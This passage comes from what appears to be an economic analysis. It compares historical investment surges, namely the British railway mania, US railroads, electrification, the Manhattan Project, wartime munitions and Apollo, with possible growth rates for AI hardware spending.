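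The earlier dates seem more sensible. By 1844 investors were already bidding up railway shares and promoters were submitting large numbers of schemes to Parliament. If that counts as recognition, spending barely changed in the first year, then more than doubled in each of the next two. A model that switches to a faster growth rate immediately would get the first year wrong. It would also fail to capture investors' loss of enthusiasm, much of which came before spending peaked. In 1847, a forecaster relying on the construction trend would have seen three years of very fast growth, although the share index had been falling for two.

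Pledged money overstates actual spending. By the end of 1845, shareholders in new companies had pledged £158 million, about twelve times what all British railways spent that year. Many of the planned lines were never built. Parliament approved almost 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848, but the network grew by only about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852.

The railway network grew more slowly than spending. Mileage rose fastest in 1848, by 35%, a year after spending peaked. It grew by an average of 21% a year from 1844 to 1850, so the greatest investment boom of the century roughly tripled the miles of railway open in six years.

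### Land, lawyers and prices

Companies spent some of the money on land, often bought from reluctant owners, and on the lawyers and surveyors who took each scheme through Parliament. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, includes land and legal fees in the total but does not separate them from the cost of construction.

Payments to landowners and lawyers can make a large difference to the estimated level of construction spending. If they took a quarter of the money in 1847, construction would have been 5.5% of GDP rather than 7.3%. The growth rate would be the same if that share stayed constant, but the share probably fell, because a company buys its land and fights its case in Parliament before it builds very much. Construction spending may therefore have grown even faster than the table suggests.

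Higher prices explain only a little of the surge. Wholesale prices rose 20% between 1844 and 1847, and adjusting for them lowers average growth from 106% to 94% a year. The adjustment matters most in 1847, when it cuts growth from 46% to 30%. But a wholesale index is a poor guide to the cost of building a railway, especially in a year when failed harvests made food expensive.

A better check is to compare investment with miles of railway built. By 1844 companies had invested £77.5 million in 2,148 miles of railway, or about £36,100 a mile. Over the next six years they invested another £168.3 million and opened another 4,473 miles, at about £37,600 a mile. The cost per mile rose by around 4%, so almost all the increase in spending went on building more railway. The comparison is rough, because some of the later money paid for lines still under construction and the later lines may have crossed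 easier country. Still, it gives some support to using money as a stand-in for output, as Davidson does with chips.

Companies did spend far more than they had told their investors to expect. Odlyzko puts construction costs about 50% above the original projections.

### What limited construction

Britain's railway boom began when much of the country's labour and capital was idle. In a novel published in 1880, the former prime minister Benjamin Disraeli recalled abundant money, masses of unemployed workers, and blast furnaces relit to meet demand from the railways. He had political reasons to exaggerate, having once campaigned for public loans to Irish railways. But Britain was in fact coming out of a deep depression in 1843, and an economy with idle workers and furnaces can expand construction faster than one where they are already in use.

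Railway promoters ran short of engineers and surveyors first. In the early 1840s the head of the engineers' professional institution advised students to prepare for work abroad, because Britain seemed to have most of the railways it needed. By the autumn of 1845 promoters were waking engineering students in the middle of the night to draw up plans before the November deadline.

Labourers were easier to find. They built the lines almost entirely by hand and could learn most of the work quickly. At the peak in 1847, the companies had roughly twice as many labourers as the British Army had soldiers. The semiconductor industry depends much more on specialists.

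From 1846 the main constraint was probably money. Mitchell thought railway companies got it from new saving by people eager to own railways, cuts in other kinds of investment, and funds that investors brought home from abroad. He suspected that most of the cuts fell on inventories, the stocks of goods that businesses keep on hand. In Odlyzko's table, investment outside railways rose from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, which is consistent with Mitchell's guess if the table leaves out inventories.

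The strain on shareholders affected share prices. Campbell examined 971 calls for instalments and found that a company's shares fell by an average of 9.7% relative to other railway shares in the week it made a call. In 1848 the average fall was 16.1%. The overall fall was about half as large when measured over five weeks, so part of it came from a temporary shortage of cash, as investors sold some shares to pay the instalments on others. A financial panic in the autumn of 1847 made borrowing harder, and a parliamentary committee listed railway spending among the panic's causes. A year later several leading companies announced that they would not go ahead with much of what they had planned.

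The railways were also earning too little. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848, as companies opened lines through places with less traffic. In 1850 the industry took in £12.7 million on £245.8 million of capital, or 5.2%. Running costs used up about half of that, leaving 2.6%, which was less than the roughly 3% investors could get from government bonds.

Economic historians disagree about whether investors should have foreseen this. Odlyzko argues that by the middle of 1846 anyone could have worked out from published figures that there would not be enough traffic. Campbell finds that shares in new railways were not very expensive. The new railways needed to pay dividends of about 5.3% to match the yields on other companies' shares, when established railways were paying up to 7.2% and promoters were promising an average of 7.9%. The two claims are compatible, because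 a price can be reasonable given a forecast that turns out to be badly wrong.

How long a surge lasts depends on how long investors can keep overestimating revenue. A railway earned nothing until it opened, so investors took several years to learn that revenue was disappointing. If the lines had opened within months, investors would probably have stopped funding new ones much sooner.

### The United States and the crash of 1873

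During the American boom, companies doubled the railway network from 35,000 miles at the end of the Civil War in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872, according to the financial historian Ahamed (2026) in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*. The network grew about 10% a year, half the British rate of 1844–50, although the Americans added nearly eight times as many miles.

According to Ahamed, US railway spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of GDP, and averaged about 2.5% of GDP over the 1870s and 1880s. He dates the first of three booms from 1869 but does not give yearly figures for the rise, so we can only estimate a range for the growth rate. Assume spending peaked at 5% of GDP in 1872. If it was already at the later average of 2.5% in 1869, its share of GDP grew 26% a year. If it started from 1%, the share grew 71% a year. The British share grew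 faster than either, at 94% a year from 1844 to 1847, but the American starting points are assumptions and the range is too wide to be much use to a modeller.

American railroads raised more than three quarters of their money by selling bonds. This made them vulnerable, because a company with falling revenue can skip a dividend but must still pay interest on its debts. Many had built lines that duplicated one another or ran through thinly populated country. By the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends.

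The crash started with the Northern Pacific, a railway planned to run from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. Jay Cooke, the best-known banker in the country, had promised to raise $100 million for it. Europeans had been major buyers of American railroad bonds, but the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 disrupted their capital markets, and scandals had damaged the industry's reputation. By the beginning of 1873, Cooke had raised only $14 million. He kept construction going with his own bank's deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time.

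On 18 September 1873 the large New York banks refused to lend Jay Cooke any more money, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years a third of the country's railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost ceased.

British spending fell much more gradually than American spending. Two years after its peak, it was still more than half the peak level and nearly five times its 1844 level. The way each country paid for its railways probably explains a good part of the difference. British shareholders were legally bound to provide the money they had promised, while American companies had to keep finding new buyers for their bonds. A surge that depends on continual borrowing can presumably stop almost as soon as lenders change their minds, while one that uses money already committed will continue for a while.

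The crash set the American network back by about five years. A second boom then peaked in 1881 and a third ended in 1893, but neither matched the first as a share of GDP. A single growth rate fits this history poorly because spending rose and collapsed three times in under thirty years.

### Where the figure of 6% comes from

Comparisons between AI and the railways often put American railroad spending at 6% of GDP. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, for example, compared 6% for railroads in the late 1800s with his estimate of 1.2% for AI in 2025. The 6% figure very probably comes from Melville Ulmer's 1960 book on capital in transport and public utilities. In 2025, the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Justin Fox divided Ulmer's figures for railroad investment by GDP estimates from the website MeasuringWorth. The result was close to 6% near the start of the 1870s but averaged 2.4% over the 1870s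 and 1880s.

The 6% and 2.4% figures can come from the same data, because 6% is the highest single year and 2.4% covers two decades that include a severe crash and several years of very little building. "The late 1800s" is a loose description of the peak, since the share dropped to 0.3% in the depression after 1893.

The British figures, which are better, show a similar gap. Railway investment reached 7.3% of GDP in 1847, but for the twenty years from 1833 to 1852, which include both British booms, it comes to:

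£243.5 million / £10,358 million = 2.4%

This is the same as the American average. The match is partly a coincidence, because a different choice of years would change both numbers, but it suggests that private investors did not keep up the peak level for long in either country.

The American peak is also uncertain. Fishlow points out in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910* that the only continuous records for American railroads are of the miles they operated. Data on their capital do not exist, even in imperfect form, until the 1880s. Any figure for railroad spending in 1871 or 1872 is therefore a later reconstruction, and so is the GDP figure it is divided by. Ahamed's $400 million, at just under 5% of GDP, implies a GDP of a little over $8 billion. For the share to be 6%, spending would have to have been about $490 million, or GDP under $7 billion. Errors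 of that size are quite possible in estimates for the 1870s.

Whether the true peak was 5% or 6% of GDP makes little difference to the growth rate. Over a three-year climb from the same starting share, the higher peak adds about six percentage points to the share's annual growth rate, and somewhat more if the share was growing quickly. The choice between peak and average matters much more to a forecaster setting a ceiling on AI spending. In a $30 trillion economy, the 6% peak is $1.8 trillion a year and the 2.4% average is $720 billion.

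## Electrification in the United States

Spending on American electrification took more than forty years to peak, compared with four years from revival to peak for Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. The first commercial electric light plant dates from 1879, Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and spending by electric utilities peaked in 1924. Engineers had seen the technology's promise long before 1924, so electrification is a useful test of the idea that spending speeds up once people recognise a technology's value.

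### From steam engines to electric motors

Early power stations sold electricity mostly for lighting. They couldn't send it far, so each served a small area, and hotels, street railways and factories often built their own plants. Edison's company encouraged its customers to buy motors, which would keep its generators busy during the day, when few people needed light.

Factories switched to electricity in three steps, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces through engineers' accounts from the time. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor below the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use.

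1. From the 1880s, some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts.
2. In the 1890s, factories began to use "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft.
3. With "unit drive", which spread later, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of a factory's product, so even the largest saving was less than 1% of total costs. Unit drive offered much larger gains, because owners could arrange machines in the order of production and install overhead cranes where the shafts had been. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same machinery, floor space and workers.

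To get the full benefit of unit drive, a manufacturer had to rearrange the factory or build a new one. Unit drive also required five to seven times as much total motor capacity as group drive, since each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

The economic historian Paul David (1990) uses this history to explain why an important technology can take decades to show its effects. In 1899, twenty years after Edison's lamp, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power used to drive factory machinery. Both measures took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. Motors' share of factory power was 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929.

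David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that much of the delay arose because owners could not profitably scrap serviceable plants built for steam or water power. Electricity was also expensive until 1914–17, when state-regulated regional utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms. In the 1920s, a good climate for investment led manufacturers to build new factories designed for unit drive.

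The way utilities were organised also affected the pace of electrification. According to David and Wright, they largely escaped regulation by town governments, and holding companies attracted investment in regional networks. A utility with an established territory and regular customers could borrow against fairly steady revenue and add generators and lines as demand grew. A railway company, which earned nothing until a line opened, needed far more of its money at the start.

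### What the utilities spent

Ulmer (1960), in *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities*, estimated what private electric utilities spent on plant and equipment, excluding land, each year from 1881 to 1950. Publicly owned plants rarely had more than 5% of capacity before the late 1920s, so the series covers nearly the whole utility industry. The table shows five-year averages of his figures. Growth is the constant annual rate that connects one period's average to the next.

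| Period | Spending a year ($ million) | Annual growth | Spending a year (million 1929 dollars) | Generating capacity at end (million kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1883–87 | 3 | – | 8 | – |
| 1888–92 | 14 | 34% | 38 | – |
| 1893–97 | 22 | 9% | 65 | – |
| 1898–1902 | 59 | 21% | 145 | 1.2 (June) |
| 1903–07 | 102 | 12% | 235 | 2.8 |
| 1908–12 | 205 | 15% | 420 | 5.3 |
| 1913–17 | 171 | −4% | 281 | 9.4 |
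| 1918–22 | 243 | 7% | 248 | 14.6 |
| 1923–27 | 715 | 24% | 745 | 24.4 |
| 1928–32 | 564 | −5% | 591 | 32.6 |

For years before 1921, five-year averages are much more reliable than single-year figures, because Ulmer had no direct records of annual spending. He worked out how much the value of utilities' plant had grown between surveys, then spread the total over the years in between. When he tested his methods on 1921–32, for which he did have records, his annual estimates were off by 16% on average, while five-year moving averages were off by 2.2%.

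Ulmer's method can also produce false jumps where two survey periods meet. In his estimates, spending falls by 43% between 1912 and 1913, but the real decline was probably more gradual. He assumed that capacity grew smoothly up to 1912, which put the most spending in that year, and he then had a smaller total to divide among the next five years.

The fastest growth in the reliable data came just after the recession of 1921. Spending rose 42% in 1922, 81% in 1923 and 14% in 1924, from $271 million to $792 million, an average of 43% a year, or 36% as an instantaneous rate. Ulmer's series has a bigger rise of 103% in 1920, but he based his annual figures for 1918–20 on a sample from three states and New York City. Some percentage rises in the early 1880s were also larger, but the whole industry was then spending a few million dollars a year at most.

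Utilities then kept spending at close to the peak rate. They spent at least $650 million every year from 1923 to 1930, and the 1930 figure was only 3% below the peak. British railway spending, by contrast, had fallen by more than three quarters five years after its peak. The Depression eventually caused a similar fall in utility spending, of 83% between 1930 and 1933.

Utility spending rose by 138% between 1915 and 1920, but construction costs roughly doubled, so real spending rose by only 18%. From 1921 to 1924, by contrast, costs fell slightly and real investment tripled.

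Even real spending is a poor guide to how much electricity the industry could supply. In 1913–17, utilities invested a third less in real terms than in the previous five years, but generating capacity rose by 76%. Plant value rose by $408–460 per added kilowatt in the years before 1912 but by only $228 in 1912–17, partly because utilities were installing larger generators. From 1902 to 1927, capacity grew by about 12.6% a year, much more steadily than spending.

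Regulation also gave utilities a reason to overstate the value of their property in their records, because the prices that regulators allowed depended on it. The Federal Trade Commission examined 91 companies and found that inflated values accounted for 18% of their assets. To allow for this, Ulmer reduced all his estimates for the years before 1921 by 16%. Without this reduction, average growth from 1904 to 1924 would be 10.5% a year instead of 11.4%, so uncertainty about the correction matters little over two decades.

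### Comparison with the figure of 1.1% of GDP

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts American investment in electrification at about 1.1% of GDP a year from 1905 to 1925. Ulmer's figures for utility spending are much lower. From 1919 onwards, they can be compared with gross national product (GNP), which was close to GDP in this period, using *Gross National Product in Current Prices for United States* (FRED, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis). Utility spending was 0.19% of GNP in 1919, peaked at 0.93% in 1924, and averaged 0.59% over 1919–25.

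For earlier years we can make a rough estimate from Devine's figures for real GNP. In 1925 utilities spent 0.83% of GNP. Since 1910 their real investment had grown by a factor of 1.81 and real GNP by a factor of 1.48, which gives a 1910 share of

0.83% × 1.48 / 1.81 = 0.68%

The same calculation gives 0.49% for 1905 and 0.37% for 1915. These estimates may be somewhat high, since the method gives 0.39% for 1920, when the actual share was 0.34%. According to Historical Statistics of the United States (2006), the economists who built the pre-1929 GNP estimates were interested in long-run trends and didn't intend to measure the timing and size of recessions accurately.

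Utility investment therefore averaged a little over 0.5% of GNP for 1905–25, about half of Van Nieuwerburgh's 1.1%. He does not define electrification where he gives that figure, but a wider definition could plausibly account for the gap. According to Ulmer, customers' own power plants still made up more than 40% of the country's capacity in 1910. Street railways and factories also spent heavily on motors and wiring. A modeller can reasonably use 1.1% for the whole buildout, but would need to know how fast the non-utility half grew before applying the utilities' growth rate to it.

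At these levels, utilities put little strain on the economy. The largest reliably recorded one-year rise in their share of GNP was 0.3 percentage points, in 1923. The share for British railways rose by 2.7 points in 1846.

### Dating recognition

Choosing the date when people recognised the value of electricity is much harder than it was for British railways, where all the plausible dates fell within a few years. The table gives average growth in utility spending from several possible starting dates.

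| Starting year | What happened | Annual growth to 1924 | Annual growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1882 | Edison begins selling electricity | 18% | 36% |
| 1895 | Hydroelectric power becomes available at Niagara Falls | 13% | 16% |
| 1904 | Most engineers expect unit drive to win for large tools | 11% | 5% |
| 1914 | Real electricity prices begin to fall substantially | 18% | 18% |
| 1921 | Utilities begin their fastest expansion | 43% | 6% |

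1895 and 1904 seem the best years to use for calibrating growth after wake-up. In 1882 electricity was a new form of lighting with an uncertain future. By 1895 General Electric was running its own works at Schenectady on group drive, and manufacturers were moving to Niagara for cheap power. By 1904 engineers were mostly arguing about which kind of electric drive to use.

Growth from either date to the peak was 11–13% a year, about half of Davidson's 22–25% for computing after wake-up, though it lasted 20 to 29 years. Spending sped up in the late 1890s, but the annual data are too weak to link this to a change in investors' beliefs. The increase was also modest compared with that of the 1920s.

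Starting in 1921 gives a rate of 43%, almost four times as high, but the main reason to choose 1921 is that spending took off then, which guarantees fast growth afterwards. Cheaper power, regional networks and a wave of factory building are the more likely causes of the surge, since nothing suggests that investors had only just discovered what electricity could do. A modeller could still use the 43% to show how quickly an established industry can expand when its customers are ready, but not to show how quickly investment grows once investors recognise what a new technology can do.

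The answer also depends on whose recognition counts. In 1895, a generator manufacturer could be fully convinced of electricity's value, while a mill owner who agreed still had no reason to replace a working steam engine. Davidson's wake-up depends on the beliefs of a few powerful actors, but the decisions of ordinary customers mattered at least as much to electrification.

### Using electrification as a precedent

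The argument for using electrification as a guide is that it was a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use and that becomes more valuable as users develop new ways of working around it. David and Wright quote the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who describe such technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions". Productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to inputs of labour and capital) grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades of growth below 1%. Utility investment also grew fastest in that decade, while manufacturers were redesigning their factories. If firms have to reorganise around AI in a similar way, spending on it could stay modest for years after people recognise its importance, then grow quickly for reasons that have little to do with investors' beliefs.

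David and Wright attribute the change to the labor market as well as to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress restricted it in the early 1920s. After 1920, industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade before, and employers began to hire more selectively and keep workers longer. The timing of the 1920s surge therefore depended partly on events that would not recur with another technology. They also complain that economists have called so many inventions general-purpose technologies, from the waterwheel to lasers, that the concept "may be getting out of hand". Because the group is so varied, a technology's inclusion in it is weak evidence about growth rates.

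A more serious objection for Davidson's purposes is that nobody was trying to electrify the country as fast as possible for most of the period. Utilities built for local customers, and there was no single goal for companies or governments to race towards. The 11–13% figure mainly measures how fast customers adopted electricity, not how fast suppliers could expand, so it is better evidence for a slow scenario than for the maximum speed of a buildout.

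## The Manhattan Project and wartime munitions

Unlike railway companies and electric utilities, which needed paying customers, the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, needed only the government's approval. The same was true of the much larger wartime expansion of munitions production. Both are precedents for how a government might spend if it wanted advanced AI as soon as possible and worried little about the cost. Munitions output is also the only historical surge Davidson used to estimate 22% growth in computing.

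### The size of the project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total. Published figures for spending in its peak year range from 0.4% to 0.9% of GDP. The lower figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The venture capitalist Tunguz gives the higher one in a comparison of AI with earlier American projects.

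The 0.9% figure almost certainly divides the cost of the whole project by a single year's output. Tunguz describes it as peak single-year spending, in 1945, and puts the amount at $36 billion in 2025 dollars. In the same table he converts $63 billion of war spending in 1944 to $1,152 billion, which means multiplying by about 18.3. Reversing the conversion gives

$36 billion / 18.3 = $1.97 billion

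The entire Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion, or about 0.9% of American GDP in 1945, which was about $228 billion.

The Congressional Research Service says Manhattan Project funding peaked in 1946, at 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending. The 0.4% figure is sound, but the year seems to be wrong. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the peak in 1944. The two percentages are consistent only if federal spending was about 40% of GDP, as it was in 1944 and 1945. By 1946 it had fallen to about a quarter of GDP.

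Using the wrong figure would more than double the estimated budget of an "AI Manhattan Project", but it would not change the estimate of how fast spending grew.

### Spending year by year

Some scientists warned in 1939 that Germany might be building an atomic weapon. President Roosevelt tentatively approved an American bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December. Employment on the Manhattan Project rose from very little in the late summer of 1942 to about 125,000 in June 1944.

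Manhattan Project spending reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Statista's *Monthly expenditure of the Manhattan Project from August 1942 to December 1946* (2023) also puts the peak in mid-1944 and gives a total of $2.19 billion. Brookings counts $1.89 billion through 1945, which leaves about $300 million for 1946.

The official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson lists annual spending. The figures below are rough estimates based on the published totals and the peak share of GDP, and could easily be wrong by $100 million in a given year.

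| Year | Estimated spending ($ million) | Annual growth | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 10–50 (assumed) | – | under 0.05% |
| 1943 | 400 | 700–3,900% | 0.2% |
| 1944 | 900 | 125% | 0.4% |
| 1945 | 550 | −39% | 0.2% |
| 1946 | 300 | −45% | 0.1% |

The 1944 figure is 0.4% of that year's GDP. The 1943 figure is based on the assumption that monthly spending rose in a straight line from almost nothing at the end of 1942 to $100 million in June 1944. The 1945 figure is the remainder of the Brookings total.

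Peak growth came in 1943, but its size depends almost entirely on what one assumes about 1942.

| Assumed spending in 1942 | Growth in 1943 | Average annual growth, 1942–44 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3,900% | 849% |
| $20 million | 1,900% | 571% |
| $50 million | 700% | 324% |

A difference of $40 million, about 2% of the project's total cost, changes peak growth by a factor of more than five. Monthly data would not remove the problem, because the monthly graph described in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* includes all earlier spending in its August 1942 figure. Growth from that month therefore has no clear meaning.

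The growth of 125% in 1944 (an instantaneous rate of 81%) is more useful because the programme was already substantial in 1943. Growth would be 200% if spending in 1943 was $300 million, and 80% if it was $500 million. Even 80% is fast, but it lasted only a year. The surge took about 18 months from final approval to the monthly peak.

Manhattan Project spending rose modestly as a share of GDP, by about 0.2 percentage points in 1943 and another 0.2 in 1944. By comparison, electric utilities added 0.3 points in 1923, and British railways added 2.7 points in 1846. The project's growth rates are extreme mainly because its spending started from almost nothing.

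### Where the money went

Brookings breaks down the $1.89 billion by site. The table groups some of its categories.

| Use | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1,005 | 53% |
| Other facilities at Oak Ridge | 183 | 10% |
| Plutonium works at Hanford, Washington | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos weapons laboratory | 74 | 4% |
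| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy-water plants | 64 | 3% |

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which is made in reactors. The facilities that produced these materials accounted for about 80% of the project's spending, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). Wellerstein also reports that 73% of all spending went to "plant" rather than operations, and he thinks "plant" probably means construction and other one-off costs.

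The Manhattan Project was mostly a construction programme. Its physicists and engineers had to solve hard problems, but their laboratories cost much less than the factories. Its budget is therefore a useful comparison for spending on chip factories and data centres, but not for research budgets.

The project was expensive partly because nobody knew which method would work. The government built two huge uranium plants at Oak Ridge that used different processes, a smaller one that used a third, and reactors at Hanford. It also built heavy-water plants as a back-up in case the graphite in those reactors didn't work. The designers of the Hanford works knew about plutonium only from studies of half a milligram.

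The government spent most of this money before anyone knew whether the plants would succeed. According to Atomic Archive, when spending reached $100 million a month, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge had operating problems, the gaseous diffusion plant lacked a suitable barrier for filtering uranium gas, and Hanford was short of fuel. An investor who released money only after each stage had worked would have increased spending much more slowly.

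### How priority claims made the speed possible

Roosevelt paid for the early research from discretionary funds, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. When he approved a larger effort, his science adviser Vannevar Bush guessed it would cost $400 million. An earlier plan had put the cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Spending over those years was around $1.3 billion, about nine times the planned amount.

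The Manhattan Project's managers had to convince very few people to keep funding it after it overspent this badly, whereas a private company would have had to convince its lenders. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check". Much of the growth in spending therefore came from cost overruns that the government was willing to accept.

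Money alone could not buy scarce materials during the war, because every military programme needed them. The government ranked orders by priority, and suppliers had to fill the most urgent ones first. The Manhattan Project could use the highest rating, AAA. Berg and Ho compare this rating with the powers an American government could use for AI today. Obtaining materials was a large enough job that the *Manhattan District History*, the project's official record, has a separate volume on it.

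The United States could manage the Manhattan Project's demands because they took only a small share of its resources. At its peak, the project employed about 0.1% of the population. Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of American electricity, according to records found by the physicist Cameron Reed and cited by Wellerstein, rather than the one seventh often claimed. The country spent more than three times as much on tanks as on the atomic bomb.

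The war took 37.8% of GDP in 1944, by Tunguz's figures, so the bomb's share of the war effort was about 1%. The project's managers could get what they needed by taking a little from many other programmes. A programme that is already large can't do this. If AI developers need a tenth of a country's electricity, a priority rating can get them power first, but someone still has to build more power stations or other users will go without.

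The project's planners also paid inflated wartime prices and cared more about saving time than money, so some of the rise in spending went toward speed rather than extra equipment. The *Manhattan District History* records that speed mattered less after the war, and managers looked for ways to cut costs without reducing production.

### Munitions output by country

The table converts the instantaneous rates behind Davidson's munitions anchor, which are 20–45% for most countries and up to 80% for the United States.

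| Instantaneous growth | Annual growth | Multiple after four years | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 2.2 | 7 |
| 45% | 57% | 6 | 90 |
| 80% | 123% | 25 | 3,000 |

At 20% a year, munitions output roughly doubles in four years, while at 45% it grows sixfold, so we can infer little about how fast a country's factories expanded from the fact that it was at war. The higher rates also could not have continued for long. No country could increase its munitions output 3,000-fold over a decade unless it had started with practically none.

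When discussing this anchor, the *Takeoff speeds report* doesn't give the yearly output or the dates behind its 20–45% range. The economic historian Mark Harrison's country-by-country data on the war economies are the natural way to check this range. Without that check, it is only Davidson's summary of the record, and a different choice of years could change it considerably. For example, a country that rearmed before the war would show slower growth from 1939 than from the year rearmament began.

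Simple arithmetic shows that America's lower starting share of GDP could explain the whole difference between its growth and other countries'. Suppose two countries each raise munitions output to 20% of GDP over five years. If one starts at 4% and the other at 0.5%, their shares grow at these instantaneous rates:

ln(20 / 4) / 5 = 32%

ln(20 / 0.5) / 5 = 74%

The hypothetical country that starts at 4% falls in the middle of Davidson's range, and the one that starts at 0.5% comes close to his American figure, even if their governments are equally determined and their factories equally efficient.

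If Davidson had put the 80% figure for American munitions into his average of anchors without adjustment, his central estimate would have been 40%, the highest rate he considers plausible, instead of 22%. He is therefore right not to treat American munitions as typical.

### Converting existing factories

Wartime governments could refit factories quickly, which is one reason Davidson lowers the munitions rate for chips. A car plant already has a building, a power supply, machine tools and trained workers. It needs new designs and some new equipment to make military vehicles, but it can start far sooner than a company that has to build a factory first.

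Conversion can produce very fast growth without adding to a country's industrial capacity. Suppose a country has 100 similar factories, five of which make munitions. If it converts another 30 over two years, munitions output rises sevenfold, at an instantaneous rate of 97% a year. The country still has 100 factories, but it produces fewer civilian goods. Once it has converted all the suitable factories, munitions output can grow only as fast as the country builds new ones or gets more output from those it has.

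Chip makers can't take over car plants, but they can similarly shift more of their own industry's existing capacity to AI. Davidson notes that the AI chip market was growing at about 30% a year, but he suspects that much of this growth displaced other chips, so he doesn't treat it as evidence of how fast the whole chip industry could expand.

When Davidson was writing, AI chips brought in less than 4% of the semiconductor industry's revenue, so their production could have grown severalfold without the industry growing. Not all of the industry's other factories could have switched to AI chips, because older ones can't make cutting-edge chips. Davidson is unsure how hard the switch would be, but he guesses it would be easier for factories making graphics processors than for those making the central processors in computers and phones. The room for growth through switching also shrinks as AI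 takes a larger share of advanced production, much as a wartime government eventually runs out of car plants to convert.

Governments and companies can also redirect finished chips. Davidson imagines one large buyer taking most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and using it to make the largest training run 100 times bigger. The Manhattan Project claimed scarce materials in a similar way. Such a purchase would let one developer scale up enormously without increasing the world's supply of chips.

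The Manhattan Project is some evidence that new factories can be built quickly. The government couldn't convert existing plants to separate uranium on the scale it needed, but it built new ones within a few years, using processes that nobody had tried at that size. If a government gave chip factories similar priority, they might take closer to two years to build than to the five at the top of Davidson's range. Data centres can be built even faster. According to Berg and Ho, xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be impressive.

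The Manhattan Project built one set of plants and then stopped. For the number of chip factories to keep doubling, companies would have to repeat the effort on a larger scale each time, and their suppliers would have to expand too. The project's success is therefore little evidence of how long such growth could continue.

### Conditions for wartime growth

The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. It argues that the two earlier programmes responded to a foreign threat, had one clear goal, and produced technology for the government's own use. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including cheaper energy, more secure supplies and less pollution. It also had to produce technology that private customers would buy.

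A government can recognise that a problem is extremely important and still spend much less on it than it would in a war. President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but funding for energy research peaked at only about 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the Manhattan Project's share. Germany's atomic programme is another example. Wellerstein thinks its scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to building the industry a bomb required.

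The American wartime figures therefore depend on a state that could command resources, a deadline set by an enemy, and no need for revenue. None of these conditions normally applies to an AI company. It may face pressure from competitors, but it can't order a supplier to abandon another customer, and its investors will eventually want a return. The United States does have some legal powers to direct production outside a major war. The Defense Production Act lets the government give priority to orders it considers essential, and Berg and Ho note that the government invoked it more than 100 times during the covid-19 pandemic.

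The Manhattan Project's goal also limited how long its spending surge lasted. Spending peaked about a year before the first bomb test because the builders had finished much of the construction. AI developers may have no equivalent stopping point. If larger clusters keep producing more valuable AI, a government could keep building them after the first project succeeds.

AI spending would, however, start from a much larger base. Berg and Ho projected commercial spending on AI hardware at nearly twice the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Doubling that spending in a year would take another 0.75% of GDP, more than three times what the Manhattan Project added in either of its years of rapid growth.

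## Apollo and the growth of federal research after 1950

Apollo, the programme that put Americans on the Moon, had a single goal and a single customer, as the Manhattan Project did. But NASA, the civilian space agency, had to defend its budget in public every year, so its finances are much better documented than the Manhattan Project's. The date of recognition is also unusually clear. In January 1961 the outgoing Eisenhower administration asked Congress for $1,110 million for NASA's next fiscal year, 15% more than the agency had just received. President Kennedy added $126 million in March and another $549 million in late May, when he proposed a Moon landing. Congress eventually provided $1,825 million, 89% more than in the previous fiscal year.

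Davidson worried that his model leaves out sudden jumps of this kind. The May amendment raised the request already before Congress by 44%, which is equal to about two years of growth at his central rate for hardware research. NASA was able to use the money quickly partly because it had been considering a crewed landing since 1959, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

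### Appropriated, committed and spent

Congress appropriates money, which gives an agency permission to use it. The agency then commits (or "obligates") the money by signing contracts, and spends it when it pays the contractors, sometimes years later. NASA could also carry unused money for research and construction from one year to the next.

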